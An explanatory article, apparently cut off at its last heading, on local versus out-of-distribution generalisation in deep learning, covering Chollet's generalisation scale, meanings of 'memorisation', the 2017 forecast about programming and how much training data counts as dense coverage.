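# Local and out-of-distribution generalisation in deep learning: memorisation, dense training data and the evidence from chess

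## What is the difference between local generalisation and handling something new?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a system's ability to handle cases that differ from those it has already met. The difference can be small or large. A program that recognises a cat in a new photograph is generalising, but it has already trained on thousands of labelled cat photographs. A traveller who finds the way to a hotel in an unfamiliar city is also generalising, with no such closely matched experience to draw on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, called the program's kind local generalisation and argued that deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, had not got beyond it. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems "merely memorise" arises because people mean different things by a new case.

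### Training, testing and the shared distribution

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a deep network arranges its calculations in many layers. The weights start out random, so the outputs are random too. Developers then supply examples that each pair an input with the desired output, such as a photograph with the label "cat". The network computes an output for the photograph, and a loss function measures the gap between that output and the label as a single number. A procedure called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this number. After many rounds, the total loss over the examples is low. In symbols, for examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), training adjusts a network h to make the sum of L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where L is the loss function.

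The loss measures error only on the training photographs, so a network with enough weights could drive it to zero by storing every answer and still be useless on the next picture. Developers therefore hold some examples back and score the finished network on those. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers usually hold back two portions, a validation set and a test set. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of Chollet and Matthew Watson's 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, explains that each time developers adjust the design in response to a score, a little information about the held-back examples leaks into the design. They therefore tune against the validation set and keep the test set for a single measurement at the end.

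*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits long used as a benchmark, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits. That score alone does not establish how well the methods will do on other data. A machine-learning lecture at the University of British Columbia (UBC) illustrates this with a small table of what people ate and whether they fell ill. If an adversary builds the test set by copying the meals and swapping the labels "sick" and "well", a program that learned the training table perfectly gets every case wrong. Success on the training cases implies nothing about the test cases unless the two are linked in some way.

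Using a test score to predict performance on new cases usually relies on the assumption that all the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that the training and test cases are all drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible case. The test score then estimates how well the network will do, on average, on further cases from that distribution. *Peril of Overfitting*, a page of Google's introductory course, adds that the test set must be large enough and must not be used repeatedly. Even then, the score doesn't estimate performance on cases from a different distribution. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Thomas Dietterich (2017) said that learning theory gives guarantees only when the training and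 test distributions are equal.

### Chollet's scale

An ordinary test score measures success on unseen cases of a familiar kind. Chollet ranks this ability second lowest on his four-level scale.

The scale ranks the ability to handle novelty and uncertainty, not skill. At the bottom are systems that do not generalise at all, though some of them are flawless. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible board will never lose, but Chollet says it does not generalise because no board is new to it. The same is true of a sorting algorithm that has been proved correct for every list.

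Chollet defines local generalisation as a system's ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a clearly bounded group of tasks, once it has had enough examples to cover that distribution densely. The standard example is a classifier that has trained on many labelled 150-by-150-pixel photographs of cats and dogs and can sort new photographs of the same kind. A case can be new in every detail and still fall under this definition. Some researchers test game-playing systems on levels the systems have never played, made by a program that can generate endless levels. Chollet counts this as local generalisation too, because the new levels come from the same source as the training levels.

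Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a domestic robot that can pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to enter a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Nobody has listed all the ways kitchens differ, and the robot may find the coffee in the freezer or a kettle with a broken switch. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached this level.

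Extreme generalisation, the highest level, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. Chollet's only example is biological intelligence, in humans and possibly some other species. Even human intelligence has limits, since people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but remarkably bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore declines to add a fifth level for a universal intelligence that could handle any task in the universe.

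Chollet presents the levels as qualitative, and the boundary between broad and extreme generalisation is unclear. It depends on how widely one defines the known domain, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a coffee-making robot that mends the kettle has left its domain. The boundary between local and broad generalisation is clearer, because it depends on whether anyone prepared the system for the kind of variation it meets.

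### Known and unknown unknowns

Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, which is adaptation to known unknowns, from the higher levels, which deal with unknown unknowns. The *Future of AI* chapter of Deep Learning with Python gives the most exact definition. Known unknowns are factors of variation that developers anticipated while building the model and that the training data feature extensively. Camera angle and lighting are examples in pet photographs. The developers don't know what angle the next picture will have, but they knew that angles vary, and the training set contains many of them. An unknown unknown is a kind of variation that neither the system nor its developers anticipated.

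A variation can meet one condition for being a known unknown, that engineers anticipate it, without meeting the other, that the training data covers it. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, consider a self-driving system trained only on American roads that then has to drive in Britain, a transfer they call exceedingly ambitious. Engineers know that the British drive on the left, so they can anticipate the difference, but the training data doesn't include it. The engineers' knowledge doesn't help a network that depends on its examples until someone collects or simulates British driving.

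Dietterich had already centred an address on these phrases before Chollet used them in AI, and he defined them somewhat differently. In his definitions, known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns are the aspects that the system's models do not capture. A medical program that assigns probabilities to a list of diseases is dealing with known unknowns, but a disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown. The two distinctions usually agree, although Dietterich's depends on what the model represents and Chollet's on what the developers foresaw and sampled.

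One of Dietterich's own projects shows how a system can fail on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. A group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to identify 54 groups of freshwater insects, which scientists count to monitor the health of streams. It did well on a separate test set. Then the group realised that real samples from a stream would also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other species of bug. The system had divided the space of possible images into 54 regions, one for each group, so it would classify any twig as an insect. The obvious repair was to reject any image on which the system had low confidence. With the threshold set to balance the two kinds of error, 20% of the real insects were classified as novel and 20% of the novel objects were classified as insects. The group now knew to expect twigs, but the next stream may contain something else it hadn't thought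 of, such as a bottle cap, and no list of things that aren't insects could be complete.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption. Under it, a model trained on cats and dogs works as if no other classes exist. Lehman and colleagues similarly criticise the mathematics of the field because supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, assumes that the test distribution is identical to the training distribution. Under that assumption the world doesn't change, so unknown unknowns cannot occur.

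Other writers use "unknown unknowns" more loosely. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that got white dogs wrong because its training data happened to link an animal's colour with its species. White dogs are familiar to people, but the classifier's makers had not noticed the gap in its data. This kind of failure is common, and adding dogs of more colours to the training data will fix it, but not every surprise can be fixed by adding examples.

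### New to whom?

Whether the white dogs are new depends on whose experience counts. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally defines novelty as something unknown to another thing at a moment in time, so something can only be novel to someone or something. Chollet defines system-centric generalisation as a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered, which is what the ordinary held-out test measures. He defines developer-aware generalisation as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

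A program that learns nothing shows why the developer has to be taken into account. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs by the shape of the ears and the length of the muzzle. The program itself has not been given any photographs, so on the system-centric view all of them are new to it, including the thousand the engineer studied. That is too generous, because the rules are based on the engineer's experience, and a fair test has to use photographs that the engineer did not see either. Chollet describes developer-aware generalisation as what one gets by counting the developer as part of the system.

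The same problem arose in intelligence testing for machines in the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Chollet argues that the program's author, who had access to the types of puzzle, solved them himself and then wrote the solution down as a program. This matters when someone uses the program's score as evidence that it could handle a different task. The score is enough for a customer who only wants those puzzles solved, and Chollet grants that task performance is a good measure when the task is the whole goal.

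A recent case from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is harder to classify. The foundation tests AI models on small puzzle games that come without instructions. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it hired researchers to build harnesses, meaning software that feeds a model observations and carries out its actions. The researchers worked from three of the games, and the foundation then tested their harnesses on the full public set, which they had not been able to see. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% inside a harness. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement in the first game came from the people who wrote the harness. The foundation bars such software from its official ranking for this reason, and concludes that harness performance does not carry over to unseen games. But neither of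 these two games was among the three the researchers had worked from, so the harness that scored 97.1% did carry over to a game they had not targeted. Their knowledge of the genre helped in one new game and not in the other, which shows that developer-aware novelty is also a matter of degree.

Large language models train on much of the public internet, and no developer has read all of that text. A problem can therefore also be new to everyone at the company but common in the model's training data. Chollet's definition excludes such problems because it requires that neither the model nor its developers have encountered the situation before, but this is hard to establish in a given case.

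### Three things "it only memorises" can mean

Critics who say a system only memorises may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

The narrowest is lookup, in which the system stores the answer to each training input and returns it when the same input comes up again. A student who has memorised last year's exam answers does this. Lookup is the easiest claim to refute, because a pure lookup system has no answer for an input it has not stored. Good results on a held-out test rule it out, provided that the training data contained no copies of the test questions.

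Pattern reuse is a wider claim than lookup. It means that the system applies a habit from training to a new input, whether or not the habit fits. The textbook by Chollet and Watson gives an example. Many web pages contain the trick question of which is heavier, a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers, and the right answer is that they weigh the same. For some months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, it would also say that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers. The textbook describes this as repeating a memorised answer, but it was pattern reuse without lookup in the strict sense, because ChatGPT gave the familiar question's answer to a new question. If the altered question had been in the training data with its own answer, lookup would have produced that answer, which would very likely have been correct.

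Reusing a learned pattern is perhaps not a fault in itself. A child who carries the one in an unfamiliar sum also reuses a pattern, and nobody minds because the pattern fits. Reuse is a problem only when the pattern doesn't fit and the system fails to detect this.

The third claim is that the system interpolates, meaning it estimates an output from those of surrounding examples. If a flat of 50 square metres sold for 100,000 euros and one of 100 square metres sold for 200,000, a reasonable guess for 75 square metres is 150,000. Interpolation can therefore produce outputs that appear nowhere in the data. It can also produce the feathers mistake, because two questions that differ by one number lie close together and a smooth formula tends to give close inputs the same answer. Pattern reuse describes how a system behaves, and interpolation is one mechanism that would produce that behaviour.

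People use "interpolation" to mean staying within either of two regions. One is the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of training examples. The other is the data manifold, a surface of far fewer dimensions than the input space, on which natural data are thought to lie. Averaging two handwritten digits pixel by pixel stays inside the convex hull but usually produces a smudge rather than a digit. Moving from one digit to the other along the manifold produces intermediate shapes that still look like writing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that the line between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to draw in practice because researchers disagree about what region a set of training data spans. Chollet's case against deep networks concerns interpolation along the manifold, so showing that a network answers questions absent from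 its training data is not evidence against it.

### Out of distribution does not mean new

The term "out of distribution" can cause a similar confusion. Suppose every cat in the training set was photographed in a bright studio, and the next photographs are taken in a slightly darker room. The new photographs come from a different probability distribution, so they are out of distribution by definition, but they show the same kind of animal and the task of naming it is the same. When the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the relation between input and label P(y | x) does not, the change is usually called covariate shift.

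Even small shifts like these can make a model fail. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. In a field study in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was less than ideal. These images were out of distribution, but hardly anything about them was new. The natural remedy is to add darker photographs to the training set, which makes lighting a known unknown and brings the same dim images into distribution. An unfamiliar game with unstated rules is different because the player has to work out what the task is.

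The result of an out-of-distribution test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed and by how much. A system may fail on a trivial shift, as the eye model did, or pass on one so mild that passing is no evidence that it can deal with the unforeseen. Freiesleben and Grote object to the term partly because it leaves open which other distribution a model is supposed to cope with. Strictly speaking, the term also describes the source of the photographs rather than any single photograph, since one dark photograph might be a rare case from the bright studio, taken on a day when a bulb failed.

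### Chess terms

Chess makes some of these distinctions easier to test because its rules are fixed and complete. Dietterich lists it among the fully known worlds, where more computation can resolve any remaining uncertainty. An engine is a program that plays chess. Most engines rely on search, which means they explicitly examine possible moves, the replies to those moves and so on before choosing one. An engine without search picks its move directly from the current position. The Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number derived from results. Against an opponent rated B, a player rated A should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point, so a lead of 200 predicts a score of about 76% and a lead of 400 about 91%. Centipawn loss measures how much worse a move is than the best one a strong engine can find. The engine values the position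 after each of the two moves in hundredths of a pawn, and the loss is the difference, so giving away a pawn for nothing loses roughly 100. Chess960, or Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game begins, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colour and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible arrangements, including the ordinary one. The rules stay the same apart from an adjustment to castling, but memorised openings are of little use in nearly all of the 960.

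## Why might deep networks generalise only locally?

Chollet's argument starts from how deep networks work, so it is meant to apply to networks of any size. He published it in 2017 on the Keras Blog, in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras is a software library he created for building networks), and much of it reappears almost word for word in the 2025 edition of Deep Learning with Python. It has five premises:

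1. A deep network is a chain of simple, continuous transformations that together turn each input into an output.
2. Gradient descent fits this chain to a finite sample of inputs and outputs, point by point.
3. Natural data, such as photographs and speech, lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs.
4. A trained network handles a new input by interpolating between training examples along its own approximation of that manifold.
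5. If the training examples lack some kind of variation, the network's approximation lacks it too.

If all five hold, the outputs stop making sense once inputs vary in ways that the examples did not.

### The crumpled paper and the rocket

A network receives every input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A network is continuous if its output never jumps, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. Chollet attributes this property to gradient descent, which has to calculate how the loss responds to slight adjustments and cannot do so if the output jumps.

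He compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper. The sheet is two-dimensional, even when crumpled into a three-dimensional ball. Suppose photographs of cats lie on the left half of the sheet and photographs of dogs on the right. In the ball, the two halves touch in dozens of places, and no straight cut separates them. Each layer of the network makes one simple movement, like a hand pulling at a fold, until the sheet is flat and one straight cut separates the cats from the dogs. The sheet never tears, so a new cat photograph that lies among known ones stays among them and ends up on the correct side. The movements act on the whole space, so they also move points in the air beside the ball, but no training example determined where those points should go.

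Chollet's other example is landing a rocket on the Moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right launch settings, enough to sample the possible launches densely. People worked out the physics instead, and can calculate a launch that succeeds in one attempt or a few. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, draws a similar contrast from astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's next positions by interpolating from his tables of its past positions, whereas Johannes Kepler could derive them from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

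The rocket comparison is somewhat unfair, since people start with a theory that took centuries to develop and the network starts with nothing. The network could run its millions of trials in a simulator instead of with real rockets, but people would first need the compact theory to write the physics into the simulator, which rather supports Chollet's point.

### What continuity allows

Freeborn agrees that networks are literally curve fitters and gives the formula for a common type. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation written max(0, z) and known as ReLU. The network divides the input space into flat-sided regions. Inside region k it computes a linear formula, f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ, and the pieces join at their edges without gaps.

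In 2017 Chollet concluded that networks, being continuous, cannot express most of the programs one might want them to learn, and added that even sorting was tremendously difficult to learn. Sorting numbers, however, is also continuous, because a slight change to one number changes the sorted list only slightly. A network can also sort exactly using the ReLU operation, max(0, x). The larger of two numbers a and b is b + max(0, a − b), and the smaller is a − max(0, a − b). With 4 and 7, max(0, 4 − 7) is 0, so the formulas give 7 and 4. Chaining enough of these comparisons sorts a list of any fixed length, so there is a network that sorts five numbers perfectly.

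Continuity does not rule out tasks with discrete answers either. A classifier computes continuous scores for "cat" and "dog", and ordinary software then picks the higher one, so the output becomes discrete only at the last step. The 2025 textbook concedes that one could reason to some extent by embedding discrete programs in continuous manifolds, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of separate points.

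But gradient descent may not find the weights of a perfect sorting network from examples, even though such a network exists. According to the textbook, training a network to sort five numbers takes a massive amount of data and still leaves occasional mistakes, and sorting ten means training again on even more. It describes similarly high but imperfect accuracy for addition. Chollet wrote in 2017 that a suitable network might exist and still not be learnable. Experiments can test this claim about what training tends to find, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that no such network is possible.

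### What a finite sample leaves open

Many formulas fit any finite set of points. For example, y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. The training examples therefore don't determine what a network does on other inputs. Chollet's conclusion depends on the network going wrong on those inputs, which the examples don't guarantee either.

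Some of the difference comes from the network's design. Image networks commonly slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so they can often recognise a cat in a corner where no cat appeared in the training images. Chollet and Watson acknowledge the role of design elsewhere in Deep Learning with Python, writing that a model contains only the assumptions in its architecture and the data it trained on. The fifth premise would be more accurate as the claim that a network misses variation that is missing from both its examples and its design.

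A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line as the input moves in any fixed direction. A network that has learned y = x² almost perfectly between −1 and 1 will therefore diverge from the true curve far outside that range.

Networks can also fail on inputs that seem close to the training data. Freeborn describes an experiment by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers as examples. It handled other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. If the network receives its numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0, so no example required the last digit of the output to be 1. An odd number such as 7 differs from every training example in that digit, even though it looks like an easy interpolation between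 6 and 8. Whether an input is near the training data depends on how it is represented, and a person may not guess which inputs are far away.

### Interpolating between programs

The manifold premise is most convincing for images. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 1,889 digits, and almost none of them look like handwriting. The few that look like handwriting blend gradually into one another. The textbook extends the premise to natural language. Exact symbols fit it less easily, because there is no sum halfway between 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, and deleting one bracket can stop a program from running.

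Chollet argues that large language models interpolate between procedures as well as between facts. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) starts from Word2Vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Its developers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", though nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet proposed that language models contain millions of far more complicated functions of this type, which he called vector programs. In the request "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

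In this account, a language model is an interpolative database. An ordinary database returns only the entries someone stored, but this one is continuous, so a slightly reworded prompt selects a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently. Users can retrieve much more than the developers stored, although some of it will be false. In 2023 Chollet presented this as only one of several useful mental models. By 2025, Chapter 15 of *Deep Learning with Python* flatly described such models as "fundamentally interpolative".

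Interpolating between procedures should generalise further than interpolating between photographs, because blending two procedures gives a new procedure that works on any number of inputs, not just one more image. Chollet accepts that models can interpolate between procedures but still counts the result as local generalisation. In a statement reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he distinguishes two activities that people call reasoning. One is applying a known method, as when a pupil who was taught how to solve ax + b = c fills in new values for a, b and c. The other is working out that method unaided, knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He says that language models on their own can do the first but not the second.

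Chollet had compared the two abilities to a studious child and a smart one who improvises. A reader who replied to his statement did not see why the abilities differed in kind, and asked why the first child could not be GPT-4 and the second GPT-6. The objection has some force, because if stored programs form a continuous space, a new method may be near or far from them, and Chollet does not say how far local generalisation extends.

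Randall Balestriero and colleagues raise a better-known objection, that new inputs in high-dimensional spaces almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Freeborn points out that this is compatible with interpolation along the manifold.

### Models that write out their working

The premise that a network is a single chain of transformations describes a modern language model less well when the model writes out intermediate steps. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token from the text so far, adds one token, and runs again on the longer text. Each run uses the same chain of transformations, but choosing a token is a discontinuous step, and the number of runs can vary with the problem.

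This means that, to sort a long list, the network only has to learn to compare two neighbouring numbers, swap them if they are in the wrong order and write down the result. Enough repetitions will sort a list of any length that fits in the model's working text. Each step can go wrong, however, and over many steps a modest improvement in reliability can look like a new ability. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a hundred steps will all be right only about 37% of the time, compared with about 99% of the time if each step has a 99.99% chance.

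Chollet's later statements allow for this. The 2025 textbook says that recurrent networks, an older type, have slightly fewer limitations because they apply the same transformation repeatedly in a loop. It treats searching through written reasoning steps as a form of test-time adaptation. In his statement on reasoning, he also said that models cannot adapt to novelty until someone uses them "in a search loop" or something similar. His argument is therefore about a network that answers without searching or learning during the task. Many current systems contain such a network as one component, but they do not necessarily share its limits.

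### The 2017 forecast about programming

The 2017 essay had no such restriction. Chollet asked readers to imagine a dataset of hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written to meet it. Even with this dataset, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the right codebase. He gave this as one example of a general limit, arguing that anything that required reasoning, including programming and the scientific method, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...".

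Models now routinely write software from descriptions, so the forecast was wrong. According to Platformer, a user of the programming site Replit types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the application. Whether the argument behind the forecast was also wrong depends partly on how the models learned to program.

Language models learn from more than matched descriptions and code. They train on a very large amount of ordinary text and code, and developers can then let them practise. In a passage reposted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says practice is possible when a model can start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically. Programming meets these conditions because a computer can test a program in seconds, and training can then reinforce whatever passed. This produces an enormous number of graded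 examples that no engineer had to write. If these examples explain the models' success at programming, Chollet was wrong in 2017 about how much data could cover, but he may still have been right that networks generalise only locally.

That is more or less Chollet's own answer. In December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his puzzles, he wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a system which memorises, fetches and applies programs can reach any level of skill at any task, given appropriate training data, but cannot adapt to novelty. In a later interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, he attributed the success of coding agents to automatic checks such as unit tests and to their ability to model how code executes. He did not think it necessarily showed higher fluid intelligence, his term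 for the ability to handle unprepared-for problems. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of his foundation's analysis, similarly states that automating a field requires a model that already has adequate knowledge of it and a way to verify results.

This is a considerable change from 2017, when Chollet thought that no amount of data would bring programming within reach. By 2024 he thought the right data would do so for any task. He still sees a limit on novel tasks, but that limit is harder to test. If he can explain every success by saying that the training data must have covered the task, no success can count against him. A fair test needs a measure of coverage that people agree on before they see the result. The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a task. "Writing software" includes countless programs that nobody has written, so treating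 it all as one familiar task counts a great deal of novelty as local generalisation.

If models do well on work that no computer can check automatically, practice against automatic tests cannot be the whole explanation for their success. Yann Dubois of OpenAI says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that the company has applied many of the tools it built for checkable problems more generally to real-world uses. But OpenAI sells these models, and his remark is a general impression without measurements.

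Chollet also regards advanced agentic coding as a kind of machine learning, zby reports in *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*. Agents revise a program until it meets its specification and passes its tests, and people then use it without reading it. He expects the usual failures of machine learning, including programs that fit the specification too closely and "Clever Hans" shortcuts, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Running such software on cases that its tests left out would check this prediction.

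The 2025 textbook keeps the rocket example and the claim that networks cannot express most programs, but it illustrates the limits with addition instead of product descriptions. Chollet writes that models four or five orders of magnitude larger than those of 2017 have made no progress on adapting to novelty, because they are still curves that gradient descent fits to data. Later in the same chapter, he says that "everything changed" in 2024, when systems began to search or learn during the test. Both statements can be true only if the first is about models that do not search or learn during the test.

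### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

Chollet also proposes an explanation of how people cope with novelty. His kaleidoscope hypothesis is that the world seems endlessly novel, but everything in it recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", much as a kaleidoscope produces endless patterns from a few glass beads and some mirrors. He imagines someone from the 17th century who sees a jet plane for the first time and uses familiar concepts to describe it as a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings.

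On this view, intelligence requires the ability to extract reusable parts (Chollet calls them abstractions) from experience and the ability to recombine them on the spot to model a new situation. Recombination matters because a thousand abstractions can form about eight trillion sets of five, far more than anyone could meet or memorise. A person who knows the thousand abstractions and how to fit them together doesn't need to have seen each set before.

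He writes that deep networks do a decent job of acquiring abstractions, although they need far more data than people do. His main criticism is that they have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". The weights stay fixed after training, and he holds that a fixed database allows only retrieval.

Fixed weights do not by themselves limit a network to local generalisation. A pocket calculator's circuits never change, yet it can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Similarly, a Python interpreter is a fixed program that can run code that will be written next year. A network with fixed weights could in principle work the same way. The prompt would supply the parts, and the network's intermediate calculations, which differ for every prompt, would hold the new combination. Whether training produces such networks is a separate, factual question.

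Chollet's textbook cites work by Dziri and colleagues for the claim that language models are entirely incapable of composing functions, meaning feeding the result of one into another. But another of the textbook's examples seems to show a model doing this. In the textbook's account, a model asked how to sort a list in Python and told to answer like a pirate retrieves its knowledge of sorting and then applies a pirate-style program to it. This composition is shallow, and perhaps there is enough pirate talk online to make it easy, but it still suggests that the ability is limited and unreliable rather than absent.

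Freeborn's position lies between Chollet's and that of people who credit networks with full understanding. He measures understanding partly by compression. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data outright, L(H) the number needed to state a rule, and L(D | H) the number needed for whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The rule captures a regularity in the data when L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D). For example, a list of a million correct sums is very long, but the procedure for addition is short and, given the numbers to be added, leaves nothing unexplained. Freeborn also requires the regularity to hold in new data from the same source.

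By this standard, Freeborn thinks deep networks often understand something, but in pieces. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that they typically learn many rules that are each reliable in a limited area, whereas a scientist would look for a few that apply everywhere. He agrees with Chollet that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the data manifold. They disagree about networks' successes, which Chollet describes as retrieval and Freeborn as partial understanding. Freeborn's description lets the kaleidoscope idea apply to a system by degrees, because the system might reuse even a rule that works only in a limited area.

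Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, and Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) discuss them in *Position*. They argue that some useful qualities of language models do not follow from good statistical generalisation and need a separate explanation. Their main reason is that these models are non-identifiable, which means that the probabilities a model learns to match do not single out one model. Two language models could then fit the same text equally well and still behave differently on a prompt unlike anything in it. If so, knowing what the training data covered is not enough to predict whether a language model will fail or succeed on something new.

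## How much training data counts as dense coverage?

Chollet's definition of local generalisation requires training examples that sample a distribution densely, but it doesn't specify how many. Deep Learning with Python says only that the examples should cover the whole data manifold, especially near decision boundaries, where a small change to the input changes the right answer. Simple geometry gives a rough estimate, which for most natural data is far larger than any dataset, so networks that do well must be relying on something besides closely packed examples.

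### The cost of filling a space

Suppose the possible inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, and the training examples sit on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. Covering the square takes about 10 × 10 = 100 points, and covering a cube at the same spacing takes about 1,000. In general, covering a d-dimensional cube at spacing e takes about (1/e)^d points.

The simplest way to use such a grid is nearest-neighbour search, which stores every training example and gives a new input the answer of the closest one. Suppose the true answer is a number that changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If the closest stored example is a distance r away, the guess is wrong by at most L × r. With N examples spread evenly in d dimensions, r is roughly N^(−1/d), leaving aside a factor that depends only on d, so the error is at most about L × N^(−1/d). Halving this bound requires a grid twice as fine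 in every direction, which takes 2^d times as many examples.

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If every pixel could vary independently, d would be 784. Under the manifold premise, digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of each loop. The table shows how many examples dense coverage would need for several values of d, and its last column gives the number of grid points in each direction that 60,000 examples would allow.

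| Dimensions (d) | Examples needed at spacing 0.1 | Extra data needed to halve the error | Grid points per direction from 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 times | 245 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 times | 16 |
| 8 | 100 million | 256 times | 4 |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 8,192 times | 2.3 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | about 10²³⁶ times | 1.01 |

If digits vary in 13 independent ways, 60,000 images are enough to cover every combination of only about two settings for each. Slant, for example, could be "left" or "right", with hardly anything in between. In this naive sense, the images are not dense even on the manifold.

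However, the calculation describes the worst case, and classifying digits is easier. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) cites an earlier result in which a geometric method labelled more than 98.5% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The method reduces each image to 100 numbers and chooses the class whose training examples, or weighted averages of them, are closest. It can succeed with sparse examples because a label, unlike a general function, stays constant over large regions, so a coarse grid is enough in the middle of the region of sevens. The method makes fewer than 150 errors in 10,000, compared with about 13 for the best methods, and these errors are presumably concentrated near the boundaries between classes, as the textbook's advice would suggest.

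### Counting the dimensions

One common way to estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In d dimensions the fraction is 2^(−d), so in 13 dimensions it is one point in 8,192. The method finds the d that best fits the ratios of the two distances across the whole dataset. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) found the method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions. Above that, its estimates were usually too low.

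The method can also return a plausible intrinsic dimension for data that have none. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2. The data do not form a smooth surface, but standard estimators still return a plausible dimension once the data are slightly perturbed.

Even for images, the result depends on where one measures. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied the last layer before the output in trained image classifiers, which had 128 artificial neurons. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 activity values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. When he fed the rebuilt values back into the classifier, eight dimensions, or even four, were enough to keep its accuracy about the same. More accurate classifiers needed fewer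 dimensions.

In four dimensions, 60,000 examples supply about 16 grid points per direction, which is decent coverage. But the examples are dense in the last layer partly because the classifier has already learned to discard whatever does not help to name the digit, so their density there can't fully explain how it learned. Sharma and Kaplan note more generally that the data manifold, as they define it, depends on the task as well as the data.

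### What makes up for missing examples

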